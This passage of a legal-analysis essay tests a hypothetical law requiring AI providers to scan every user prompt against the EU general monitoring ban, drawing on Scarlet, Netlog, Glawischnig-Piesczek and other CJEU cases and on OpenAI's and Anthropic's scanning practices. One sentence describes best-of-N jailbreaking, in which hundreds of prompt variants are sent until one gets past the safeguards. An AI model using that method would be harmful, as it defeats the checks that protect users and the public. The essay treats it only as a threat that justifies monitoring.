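# Can AI providers be required to scan all user prompts for misuse? The EU ban on general monitoring as a test case

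## What would a duty to scan every prompt involve?

The European Union's ban on general monitoring stops governments from making certain online services watch everything their users send or store. It first appeared in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). In the ban's best-known applications, *Scarlet Extended* (2011) and *Netlog* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts may not order an internet provider or a social network to filter all their users' traffic for copyright infringements.

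A prompt is whatever a user sends to an AI model: text, images, files or instructions. The AI provider, the company that runs the model as a service, is often the only party besides the user that can see it. Some large providers already search prompts for misuse, mostly by choice. Misuse here means using a model to prepare or commit serious harm, whether or not the prompt itself is unlawful. Whether a legislature could make these searches a duty depends partly on exactly what the duty would require, which is easier to see after following a single prompt through the system.

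### From prompt to police report

A hosted chatbot's model runs on the provider's servers. (If people download a model and run it on their own machines, no provider sees the prompts.) Each prompt travels over an encrypted connection, and the servers decrypt it on arrival because the model needs readable text. The model processes the prompt along with the earlier messages in the conversation, then produces its answer a word or a fragment of a word at a time. This step can already include some protection, because a provider can train the model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, for example. Such refusals need no separate scanner and no record of who asked.

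Automated checks run alongside the model. The standard tool is a classifier, a program that scores a prompt or an answer for how likely it is to belong to a given category, such as weapons help. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes the safeguards in its chatbot ChatGPT, also lists reasoning models, which work through a conversation before judging it; blocklists, which catch known bad items; and hash-matching, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. These systems examine users' behaviour as well as their words, and OpenAI stresses that some risks show only over a long conversation or across several. Outside tips feed into the same process, according to OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026). The newest measure does not wait for a reviewer. According to *ChatGPT teen safety*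 (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens several times.

A duty to scan would also involve storing data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for consumer users of its chatbot, Claude. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It could therefore keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation, with no text left to check whether the user was correctly flagged.

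People read only a small part of what is scanned. At OpenAI, trained staff with limited, confidential access look at a flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, punish a breach or pass it on for closer investigation. For an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately, and it may close the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones. Users can appeal. The better figures on the scale of such enforcement come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The number of bans is a poor measure of misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions. The appeals don't give an error rate either, because someone with a throwaway account has little reason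 to appeal.

Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. This is the part that is not wholly voluntary, because US law requires a provider to report such material once it knows of it, though not to look for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026; Anthropic counts 15,079. A report may identify the user and the victim and include the material itself, as OpenAI explains in its account of the first half of 2025, and one user or one file can lead to several reports. Of Anthropic's total, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images not yet catalogued. Most of Anthropic's reports therefore rest on recognising known files, which is far easier than working out what a person means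 by a sentence.

Planned violence requires the harder kind of judgement. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a date. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but the report does not include countries, kinds of threat or outcomes. In the preceding six months, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. The company now seems to make referrals to the authorities at least as often as they ask it for what users wrote.

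A referral can lead to weeks in custody, as one of the cases that OpenAI cites shows. Rijo reports that a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

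Anthropic's threshold is less clear. ConductAtlas's comparison of the company's old and new privacy policies shows that since July 2026 Anthropic may share personal data on a "good-faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, or to address illegal activity. Anthropic applies a stricter standard to government requests, requiring valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that threatens imminent physical harm or death. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Anthropic using its discretion to report a Florida woman, who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she had told Claude about. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) documents two referrals within six weeks, and Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either. The complaint seems fair, since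 the good-faith clause permits reports without specifying when Anthropic will make them.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to consumer accounts, and the policy does not apply to content that Anthropic processes on behalf of business customers. Some organisations also have "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) restricted this arrangement from June 9, 2026 for the most capable models, those of the Mythos class. Anthropic now keeps prompts to these models, and their answers, for 30 days, including when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records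 each access. Selected organisations can still use one of these models, Fable, with zero retention, and the arrangement is unchanged for less capable models. Anthropic can scan prompts without retaining them, because a classifier can score each prompt as it is processed, but it cannot later examine many prompts together.

### Where a duty could attach

A legislature could intervene at any point along this path.

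| Stage | What a law could require of the provider |
|---|---|
| Receipt | Screen the prompt before the model processes it, and block it if the score is too high |
| Processing | Train the model to refuse certain requests |
| Answer | Check the model's output before the user sees it |
| Storage | Keep conversations for a minimum period, so that patterns come to light |
| Human review | Have a person confirm an automated flag before any sanction |
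| Ban | Close the account and keep the same user from returning |
| Report | Tell the police or another authority |

These duties differ in how far they intrude on users. A rule about how to train the model regulates a product, and the provider can obey it without looking at anyone's prompts. A duty to report, with no duty to search, applies only to what the provider has already found. Screening prompts on receipt and compulsory storage both affect every user, including the overwhelming majority whom nobody suspects of anything.

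A legal duty would also change who decides what is scanned. OpenAI and Anthropic can now tighten, loosen or abandon their checks at will, and users accept those checks by contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access. Under a statute, the legislature would choose the categories, a provider that missed something would probably be fined, and users who objected could not switch to a company that scans less. The ban on general monitoring restrains public authorities, so it does not stop a company from scanning on its own initiative, although data protection law governs how the company does it. Today's voluntary scanning is therefore good evidence that large firms can scan at scale, but it does not show that a state may order them to.

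The most demanding duty, and the one worth testing against the case law, is a hypothetical "full scanning law" modelled on the filtering orders in *Scarlet* and *Netlog*: *an AI provider must screen every prompt of every user, preventively, indefinitely and at the provider's expense, then block and report suspected misuse*. "Preventively" means before the user is under any suspicion. "Every user" rules out the exemptions that business customers have now. The wording doesn't require the provider to store conversations or to have a person review flagged prompts before reporting them. A real statute would have to settle both points.

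A duty to scan every prompt would aim to stop people from using models to build weapons, mount cyberattacks, produce or trade child abuse material, or plan violence. A scanner would have to detect these misuses in quite different ways. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and the provider may already have its digital fingerprint. A question about a pathogen is usually lawful, and the harm depends on what the person does next. To detect planned violence, the scanner has to distinguish intent from anger, fiction or curiosity.

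Anthropic makes the best argument for scanning everyone, in defence of its own retention rule: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic argues that espionage and extortion campaigns also "only surface when our safeguards classifiers can zoom out across many requests". A provider that examined only a sample of prompts, or waited for a complaint, would miss these attacks. On violence, OpenAI cites "how quickly violent intent can move from words to action". On child abuse, its *Child Protection Blueprint* aims for a framework in which "risks can be identified earlier, reports can be acted upon more quickly". OpenAI also released a new detection tool, with guidance for developers, in *Strengthening the fight against online child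 sexual abuse* (November 2026).

Neither Anthropic nor the *Blueprint* calls for a law requiring providers to scan every prompt. Anthropic is explaining a term of service, and the *Blueprint* asks American states to update their criminal statutes and encourage safety work by responsible providers. The case for a universal duty needs the further premise that voluntary scanning will stay uneven and that dangerous users will move to whichever provider checks least closely. That is plausible, and it is probably the strongest reason for a statute. But Anthropic's argument also supports more monitoring than advocates of such a law may want. If the worst attacks are visible only across many requests, screening each prompt and then discarding it will miss them too, and detecting them would require storing everyone's conversations.

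### The ban and the Charter

Disputes about EU law usually reach the Court of Justice through a reference. A national court pauses its case and asks the Court what a provision of EU law means, or whether it is valid. The Court answers, and the national court then decides the case. The answer binds that court, and other courts across the EU follow it. *Scarlet* and *Netlog* were both references from Belgian courts.

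The ban was in the E-Commerce Directive and is now in the DSA, which is a regulation. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own laws, while a regulation applies directly to governments, companies and citizens. The DSA took over the directive's rules on intermediaries when it began to apply in full on February 17, 2024, the date of the consolidated text in EUR-Lex's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000).

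Both laws protect intermediary services, which handle information that their users provide, and both recognise the same three kinds. Articles 12 to 14 of the directive's original text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, define them. A "mere conduit", such as a broadband company, transmits information or gives access to a network. It is not liable if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter the content. "Caching" is temporary copying that makes onward transmission more efficient. "Hosting" is storage at a user's request, and covers much of what a social network or a cloud drive does. A host is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about, or that it acts quickly to remove once it knows. It is disputed whether a chatbot provider fits any of these descriptions, since it writes the answers itself.

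Article 15(1) of the directive forbids member states to impose on providers, when they offer one of these three services, a general obligation "to monitor the information which they transmit or store" or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". Article 8 of the DSA keeps both prohibitions in almost the same words. *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations* (2025), a chapter in a commentary on EU digital law, reproduces the article's single sentence, which protects "providers of intermediary services" and no longer names the member states as the party it restrains.

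Only the second half of the ban mentions illegality, so a legislature could not save the full scanning law from the first half by arguing that it wants providers to look for dangerous prompts rather than unlawful ones. Monitoring everything is general monitoring, whatever its purpose. Article 15(2) let member states require providers to inform the authorities promptly of alleged illegal activity, so a duty to report can be lawful even where a duty to search is not. Neither article defines the key term, "general". EU law does permit specific monitoring, which is a duty to look for identified information or to act in an identified case, and the Court has had to draw the line between the two.

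The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights underlies the ban and binds the EU's institutions, as well as member states when they apply EU law. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces Article 1 of the DSA, which makes protecting Charter rights one of the regulation's purposes. The DSA is ordinary legislation, so the EU legislature could amend it or write an exception for AI providers, but no regulation can override the Charter because it has the same legal value as the EU treaties.

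Four rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights matter here. Article 7 protects private life and communications, so scanning a conversation interferes with it. Article 8 protects personal data, which must be used fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. Article 11 protects the freedom to express oneself and to receive information, so blocking a prompt can infringe both the user's freedom to ask the question and their freedom to receive the answer. Article 16 protects the provider's freedom to conduct a business, and requiring it to run a permanent screening system at its own cost interferes with that freedom.

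None of these rights is absolute. Article 52(1) allows a limit if the law provides for it and it leaves the essence of the right intact. The limit must also be proportionate, which means it must be necessary and genuinely serve an aim of general interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights of others. Preventing a massacre or the abuse of a child plainly counts as such an aim. The argument over the full scanning law would be about whether it is necessary and whether the aim can justify reading everyone's prompts.

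## What did the Court decide in Scarlet and Netlog?

SABAM, which brought both cases, is a Belgian company that licenses music on behalf of authors, composers and publishers. In 2004 it concluded that customers of Scarlet, an internet provider formerly called Tiscali, were using peer-to-peer software to download songs from SABAM's catalogue without permission or payment. Such software lets people copy files from one another's computers without a central service. Scarlet sold internet access and offered no downloads or file sharing of its own, but SABAM sued it, arguing that an access provider was best placed to end its customers' infringements. These facts come from *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

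SABAM relied on a sentence in Belgium's copyright act that allowed a judge to issue an injunction against an intermediary whose service other people used to infringe copyright, even if the intermediary was not at fault.

### The Belgian proceedings

In November 2004 a Brussels judge found that Scarlet's customers had infringed copyright. Before ordering anything, the judge appointed an expert to assess whether SABAM's proposed filters would work, whether they could stop only the unlawful sharing, whether there were other ways to monitor it, and what it would all cost. The expert's report of January 2007 listed 11 ways to block or filter file sharing, seven of which Scarlet could use, according to *Belgium ISP ordered by the court to filter illicit content* by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi). The expert concluded that, despite numerous technical obstacles, it could not be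 entirely ruled out that filtering was feasible. The estimated cost was at most half a euro per user per month for about 150,000 users over three years, or no more than €2.7 million in total.

On that basis, the court ordered Scarlet on June 29, 2007 to make it impossible for customers to send or receive SABAM's music by peer-to-peer software. According to SCL's *ISPs, Filtering and File-sharing* (2011), Scarlet had six months to comply and then faced a penalty of €2,500 a day. Mady, Bourrouilhou and Hughes (2008) translated the decision into English, and a blog post, *Sabam v. Tiscali (Scarlet)* (2008), reproduces the main passages. The judge thought that the cost was not excessive, and that the risk of blocking some lawful exchanges was no reason to refuse the order. The judge also thought that the ban on general monitoring limited only judges who were deciding whether a provider was liable,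 so it did not apply to injunctions. Finally, the judge compared the filter to anti-virus software and considered it a purely technical tool that identified nobody. The CJEU later ruled against the judge on all four points.

SABAM had proposed a filter made by Audible Magic, an American company, but the company withdrew in April 2008 because it could not make the filter work on Scarlet's network. Horten (2008) reports in *Belgian court verdict* that the court accepted in October that the filter did not work and released Scarlet from the payments, but still wanted it to look at other filters. One supplier quoted €900,000 for a system to control the peer-to-peer traffic of 15,000 users, or €60 a user. The expert's ceiling had been €18 a user over three years.

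Scarlet had also appealed, arguing that nobody had proved that such filters worked and that peer-to-peer programs whose contents outsiders could not check would soon defeat them. It also objected on legal grounds that the order would in practice make it monitor everything on its network, and that the filter would process customers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their connections, in breach of data protection law and the secrecy of communications. Before finding out whether an effective filter existed, the Brussels Court of Appeal wanted to know whether EU law allowed a court to order one, and it put that question to the CJEU in January 2010. The CJEU therefore did not have to decide whether an effective filter was technically possible.

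Netlog, by contrast, ran a social network on which members kept a diary, listed their hobbies and friends, and posted photos and video clips. Tens of millions of people used it every day, according to the CJEU's *SABAM v Netlog* (2012); about two million members were in Belgium, according to EDRi's *SABAM vs Netlog* (2012). In February 2009, SABAM proposed that Netlog pay a fee for the music and films on members' profiles. In June it went to court, asking for an immediate stop to the infringements and €1,000 for each day of delay. Netlog replied that this could lead to an order to filter most of what its members had stored, and SABAM did not contradict it. This time the Belgian court referred the case to the CJEU before ordering any filter.

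### Why the filter amounted to general monitoring

The CJEU described the contested filter by five features, in paragraph 29 of *Scarlet* and paragraph 26 of *Netlog*:

- it covers all electronic communications that pass through the provider's services (in *Netlog*, the information that users store on its servers);
- it applies to all customers without distinction;
- it is preventive;
- the provider alone pays for it;
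- it has no time limit.

Its job was to recognise files containing works in which SABAM claimed rights, so that the provider could block them.

The Court confirmed that rights holders may obtain injunctions against intermediaries, and that national courts must be able to order measures that prevent new infringements as well as end existing ones. But such orders must respect Article 15(1) of the E-Commerce Directive. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, a trade mark case decided earlier in 2011, the Court had already held that a provider cannot be made to actively monitor all the data of each of its customers to prevent any future infringement. It therefore only had to decide whether SABAM's filter would require such monitoring (paragraph 37).

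In paragraph 38, the Court set out four steps that the filter would involve. Scarlet would have to identify the peer-to-peer files among all its customers' communications, find those containing works that rights holders claimed, determine which of these were being shared unlawfully, and block that sharing. The first step already requires examining every communication, because a provider cannot otherwise tell which ones contain peer-to-peer files. The filter therefore required "active observation" of all communications on the network and of every customer (paragraph 39), and the order imposed general monitoring, which Article 15(1) prohibits (paragraph 40).

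The filtering in *Netlog* involved only three steps, since there was no stream of traffic to sort. Under paragraph 36, the social network would look through all its members' files for those likely to contain protected works, determine which of them members had made available unlawfully, and keep those from the public. The CJEU concluded that this meant active observation of "almost all" the stored information and of all the users (paragraphs 37 and 38). The added "almost" is useful to anyone challenging a scanning law, because it means a legislature cannot avoid the ban by leaving a small category of data unexamined.

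It did not help SABAM that it had asked Scarlet to look only for works in its own repertoire, rather than for every illegal or pirated file. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube and Cyando, Injunctions against Intermediaries and General Monitoring Obligations* concludes that what mattered was how much the provider had to look through. Christina Angelopoulos and Martin Senftleben likewise distinguish monitoring specific content from monitoring all content *for* something specific, in a study summarised by CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge. That is the natural reading of paragraphs 38 to 40, though a later defamation case complicates it.

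The two judgments are so alike that Wolters Kluwer's *SABAM v. Netlog (CJEU C 360/10) … as expected!* described the second as copied and pasted from the first. It also criticized the Court for ignoring the large technical difference between filtering data in transit and searching one's own servers. But Article 15 applies equally to information that providers "transmit or store", so the Court had little reason to distinguish the two.

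### The balance of rights

*Filtering for Copyright Enforcement in Europe after the Sabam cases* (Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2012) points out that SABAM had already lost once the Court found a breach of the directive. The Court still went on to consider fundamental rights, in paragraphs 41 to 53 of *Scarlet* and 39 to 51 of *Netlog*. Article 17(2) of the Charter protects intellectual property, but nothing suggests that this right is absolute. National courts must strike a fair balance between intellectual property and the rights of the people affected by a measure, a test the Court took from its 2008 *Promusicae* judgment.

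The CJEU first considered the provider's freedom to conduct a business, under Article 16, and gave it the most weight. It noted that the monitoring would have no end date and would protect even works not yet created (paragraph 47). It found a "serious infringement" of Scarlet's freedom, because Scarlet would have to install "a complicated, costly, permanent computer system at its own expense" (paragraph 48). This burden also breached the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property, which prohibits unnecessarily complicated or costly measures. In paragraph 49, before weighing any rights of Scarlet's customers, the Court concluded that the order did not strike a fair balance between copyright and business freedom.

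The Court was more tentative about customers' rights, saying that the filter "may also infringe" them (paragraph 50). It would affect the protection of personal data under Article 8 because it would systematically analyse all content and would collect and identify the IP addresses from which users sent unlawful files (paragraph 51). In *Netlog*, the personal data were the information connected with members' profiles. The filter might also fail to tell lawful files from unlawful ones, and so "could potentially" block lawful communications and undermine the freedom to receive and impart information under Article 11 (paragraph 52). Such mistakes are easy to make because copyright exceptions vary between member states and some works are in the public domain or free to share. The Court cited no error rate. It weighed these two rights and the provider's freedom to conduct a business against copyright,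 and found that the filter would not strike a fair balance (paragraph 53).

The Court chose not to rely on Article 7 of the Charter, which protects private life and communications, in this reasoning. It already had an alternative from the Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges decide. In April 2011, Cruz Villalón (2011), in *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL*, had examined the filter mainly as a matter of users' rights, including the confidentiality of communications under Article 7. The judges reached the same result but said much less about users.

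Scholars disagreed about how much users had gained. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that "little is won for privacy and freedom of information". They complained that the Court had given each of the users' rights a single paragraph, ignored the secrecy of communications, and failed to explain why data protection law, which allows some processing without consent, offered Scarlet no lawful ground. González Fuster (2012), in *Equilibrio entre propiedad intelectual y protección de datos*, saw the rulings as bolder, because the Court had until then rarely recognised data protection as a right separate from privacy. It had now held twice that imposing systematic processing of personal data to protect copyright failed to respect that right.

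Paragraph 53 supports González Fuster, since it lists data protection. But the Court ruled separately only on business freedom, so Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius seem closer to what decided the balance. The difference matters in practice because a government can relieve a company's burden by paying for the filter, but that does nothing for the person whose messages pass through it.

### What the Court left open

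The Court's formal answer, in paragraph 54, rules out a filter with all five features but leaves open whether a filter with only four would also fail. The Court's reasoning gives a partial answer. In paragraphs 39 and 40, where it found general monitoring, the Court relied on the breadth of the search and its preventive purpose. It relied on expense and duration later, in the passage on business freedom. If the state paid for the filter, or if it ran for only a year, the provider would have a weaker objection based on business freedom. But the filter would still seem to be general monitoring, because the provider would have to observe everything for as long as it ran.

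A government could reply that the Court listed all five features in its ruling and presumably meant each of them to matter. The later cases do not settle this. In *McFadden* (2016), the Court ruled out monitoring all transmitted information without mentioning whether the monitoring was permanent or who paid for it. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), according to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, it again described the forbidden screening as permanent and exclusively at the provider's expense.

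Narrower filters also remained possible. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an order covering all the traffic of a limited group of suspected uploaders, which would be general as to content but specific as to people. The Court did not discuss such an order.

Neither judgment shows how the Court would treat a filter with a weightier aim than protecting copyright. In the balancing passages, the Court weighed only the protection of intellectual property on SABAM's side, and it had no occasion to consider a filter that protected children from abuse or prevented an attack. By contrast, it reached its finding of general monitoring without weighing the filter's aim at all. Still, each time it stated the rule, it referred to preventing infringements "of intellectual-property rights", and a government defending another kind of filter would certainly rely on those words. The government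 could also cite recital 48 of the directive, a passage in the preamble that lets member states require hosts to take reasonable care to detect and prevent certain illegal activities. The Court quoted this recital in the legal background to *Netlog* but did not mention it again.

Both cases concerned court orders, and both Belgian courts asked whether a judge could impose a filter "on the basis merely of" one sentence in the copyright act. The Advocate General considered this the main defect, because a restriction of Charter rights needs a legal basis that is accessible, clear and predictable, and Belgium's general power to issue injunctions did not make a duty to build a filter foreseeable. Angelopoulos (2011), in *Advocate General Cruz Villalón Delivers Opinion on Scarlet v Sabam*, adds that the Opinion found no adequate safeguards, because people whose files the system blocked had no way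 to object. According to EDRi's *Privatised enforcement Series C*, the Advocate General also read Article 52(1) of the Charter as requiring that the law come from a legislative process.

A parliament could meet nearly all of this by passing a precise statute with a right of appeal. If the Court had followed its adviser's reasoning, *Scarlet* would be a weak precedent against legislation. The Court instead objected to the breadth of the monitoring and the burden on the provider, which are the same whether a judge or a parliament requires the monitoring. Paragraphs 35 and 36 of the judgment refer to "national authorities" and "national measures", terms wide enough to include statutes, and the Wolters Kluwer commentary treats the ban as applying equally to court orders and statutes.

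If an EU regulation made an exception to the ban, only the balance of rights could still prevent general filtering. In the study that CIPIL summarises, Angelopoulos and Senftleben argue that this balance would rule out general filtering even if new legislation provided for it. They may be right, but the Court did not hold this in either case. It was weighing rights in a dispute over music, where the directive's ban already supported Scarlet's position.

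### The full scanning law, feature by feature

We assume for now that the ban protects AI providers, although generative AI fits the DSA's categories poorly (Verfassungsblog, 2026). On that assumption, the full scanning law compares with SABAM's filter as follows.

| Contested filter | Full scanning law | Match |
|---|---|---|
| All communications, or almost all stored information | Every prompt | Exact |
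| All customers without distinction | Every user, including business customers | Exact |
| Preventive | Screening before any suspicion | Exact in timing, by analogy in what it prevents |
| Provider alone pays | Provider alone pays | Exact in wording, by analogy in the weight of the burden |
| No time limit | Indefinite | Exact |

The steps also correspond. The provider would examine all prompts to find those that might involve misuse, decide which of them do, and block those. It would have no separate stream of traffic to isolate first, so the process is closest to the three steps in *Netlog*.

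The CJEU called the operation of SABAM's filter active observation, even though the filter was automatic. This undercuts any objection from a provider or government that a classifier doesn't "observe" prompts because no person reads them. The Brussels judge relied on much the same idea in drawing a comparison with anti-virus software. It also made no difference that Scarlet could have checked files in transit without keeping copies, so a law would be in no stronger legal position if it let providers discard each prompt after scoring it.

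Scanning prompts would prevent harm less directly than the filter in Scarlet. When a Scarlet customer shared a pirated song, the transfer was itself the infringement, so blocking the file would have prevented it. Any harm from a prompt usually comes later and somewhere else. This difference probably makes a law requiring prompt scanning harder to defend. In paragraph 52, the Court worried that a filter would block lawful communications by mistake. A misuse scanner would deliberately block some lawful communications, because not all misuse is illegal.

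SABAM also had a catalogue of works, however long, against which a filter could compare files. AI providers have no such catalogue except for known abuse images, so their search would be wider than the one the Court rejected and easier to classify as "general".

An AI provider's position would differ most from Scarlet's on cost. Scarlet had no filter and would have had to buy one, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already run classifiers across their services. A duty to keep running them would cost such companies less than a filter would have cost Scarlet, though they would lose the freedom to change or drop the checks. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2012 that business freedom would count for less as filters became cheaper or easier to install. A small company that offers an open model and has no scanning system would be much closer to Scarlet's position.

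The Brussels judge had accepted half a euro per user per month as reasonable. The CJEU called the system costly but gave no figure, so the judgments set no threshold for how much a provider can be required to spend.

Users, however, would have a stronger case than Scarlet's customers had. An IP address identifies a connection, whereas a prompt sent from a logged-in account links an identifiable person to what they typed. That makes it more like the profile information in *Netlog*, and often much more revealing. The duty to report users to the police also has no counterpart in either judgment, because SABAM only wanted providers to block files. A mistaken report could lead to an investigation or an arrest, which is more serious than the annoyance of a wrongly blocked song.

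The full scanning law differs most from the two cases in its aim. SABAM wanted to protect its members' royalties, while the law would be meant to prevent deaths and the abuse of children, and no court would give those aims the same weight. How much this helps the law depends on who passes it. If it were a national statute, the users and the provider could rely on the Court's finding of general monitoring, which rests on the features that match exactly and didn't involve weighing aims. If it were an EU regulation that lifted the ban for AI providers, they could rely only on the balance of rights, where the weight of the aim and the existing classifiers both favour the legislature.

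## Which screening duties has the Court allowed?

The Court rejected SABAM's filters but did not rule out every duty to prevent future harm. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, decided a few months before *Scarlet*, it described measures that national courts may impose on an online marketplace. L'Oréal had found counterfeits of its cosmetics on eBay, products not meant for sale in Europe, and others without their packaging. According to the Advocate General's summary, eBay also bought keywords that attracted customers to the infringing goods. L'Oréal wanted court orders against eBay as an effective way to stop the individual sellers.

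eBay argued that a court could only order it to act on specific, clearly identified infringements. The CJEU held instead that courts must be able to order measures against further infringements (paragraph 131), and it gave two examples. A court may order the marketplace to suspend a seller who has infringed a trade mark, so that the same seller does not infringe the same mark again (paragraph 141). It may also order measures that make sellers easier to identify (paragraph 142). It may not order active monitoring of all customers' data, or a general and permanent ban on selling goods that bear the trade mark (paragraphs 139 and 140).

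An AI provider could face a similar order, for example to close the account of someone who has already used its model to write phishing emails. Such an order names a person and a type of conduct, so the provider can obey it without reading anyone else's prompts. The power to identify customers applies less clearly to AI providers, because the Court justified it for infringers who operate "in the course of trade and not in a private matter", and many people use chatbots privately.

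Under recital 47 in the preamble to the E-Commerce Directive, the ban does not prevent monitoring obligations "in a specific case". Under recital 48, states may require hosts to take reasonable care to detect illegal activities. Read broadly, this duty of care would defeat the ban, because a host can hardly detect an unknown activity without looking for it everywhere. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot override them, so the duty presumably does not extend to a general search. Recital 48 also covers only illegal activities, so it gives little support to a law that targets dangerous but lawful prompts. The Court has developed its case law from recital 47 instead.

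### One defamatory post, whoever copies it

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court allowed duties that went well beyond suspending known offenders. A Facebook user had shared a news article about Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leading Austrian Green politician, and added an insulting comment. Facebook displayed the article with her photograph. *The CJEU's new filtering case, the Terrorist Content Regulation, and the future* (Keller, 2019) translates the insults as "lousy traitor" and "corrupt oaf". Facebook did not react when she asked it to delete the comment. According to the CJEU, she then sought an order to stop Facebook from publishing photographs of her alongside the same allegations or "equivalent content". An Austrian court granted the order, and Facebook disabled access to the original post in Austria. The Austrian Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether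 Article 15 permits an order that also covers identical and equivalent posts.

The CJEU held that a court may order a host to remove or block posts identical to one that a court has declared illegal, whoever puts them online. SCL's *Orders to remove or block social media content can have worldwide reach* lists further conditions for orders that cover equivalent posts. The message must be essentially unchanged, and the post must contain elements that the order specifies, such as the name of the person concerned. Any differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" of the content.

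An independent assessment is the provider's own judgement about whether something is unlawful. A post that only reordered the same insults would not require one, because an Austrian court had already ruled on them. A post hinting that the politician had taken bribes would require one, because Facebook would have to decide whether the allegation was new and whether it was defamatory. The Court added that a host can find the specified content with "automated search tools and technologies", and it treated a search within these limits as specific monitoring.

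### Does looking for one post mean scanning them all?

Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford and was once a lawyer for Google, objects that Facebook can find the copies only by monitoring every post by every user. The Court appeared to have forbidden this in *L'Oréal v eBay*. It had also ruled out "general and permanent oversight" of customers in *Tommy Hilfiger*, another trade mark case, and allowed only measures against repeat infringements by the same customers. Keller notes that the Court departed from these cases without citing or discussing them. "General" had described monitoring that affected every user, but now seemed to describe monitoring for content that no court had specified in advance.

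IRIS Legal Observations reports that supporters of the ruling replied that hosts need not actively search all content, and only have to take more responsibility for illegal material that someone brings to their attention. This misdescribes how a filter works, because a program can't recognise a copy without comparing it with everything that arrives.

A better reply is that, although the filter scans every post, it reveals only whether each one matches a known text. A program that looks for defamation in general has to assess the content of every post. Matching also spares the provider from having to decide what is unlawful. These are good reasons to treat the two searches differently, but *Glawischnig-Piesczek* still fits uneasily with *Scarlet*, where observing everything was enough to breach the ban. Since 2019, a challenger can no longer win simply by showing that a filter scans everything.

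Keller also pointed out that if a court cannot make a platform assess content independently, the new rule apparently stops it from making the platform's employees check the filter's decisions too. Some of those decisions will be wrong. A filter that removed every post containing "fascist party", another phrase in the case, would also remove news reports and jokes between friends. Facebook users were posting more than half a million comments a minute, so an error rate of 0.1% would have meant about 500 wrong decisions a minute. The lower court in Austria had in mind a narrower filter that would act only when the phrases appeared with an image of the politician, but this would have required facial recognition on other people's photographs. The CJEU did not consider how any of this would affect users' Charter rights.

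### Copyright filters

The Court had to consider a filtering duty when Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. The article applies to services such as YouTube, which make money by organising and promoting large amounts of copyrighted material that their users upload. A service without a licence for a work is liable for the upload unless it has made its best efforts to obtain one. It must also do its best to keep specific works off the service once the rights holders have supplied "the relevant and necessary information". When it receives a proper notice, it must remove the work and try to prevent people from uploading it again.

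Poland argued that platforms could comply with Article 17 only by reviewing everything their users wanted to upload, and that algorithms would then block lawful material before anyone saw it. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU largely accepted this description. It found that Article 17 in practice requires platforms to review uploads before publication (paragraph 53) and that large services need automatic filters for this (paragraph 54). None of the EU institutions or governments defending the directive at the hearing could name an alternative. The Court also found that the filtering limits freedom of expression, and that the EU legislature is responsible for this limit even though private companies operate the filters (paragraphs 55 and 56).

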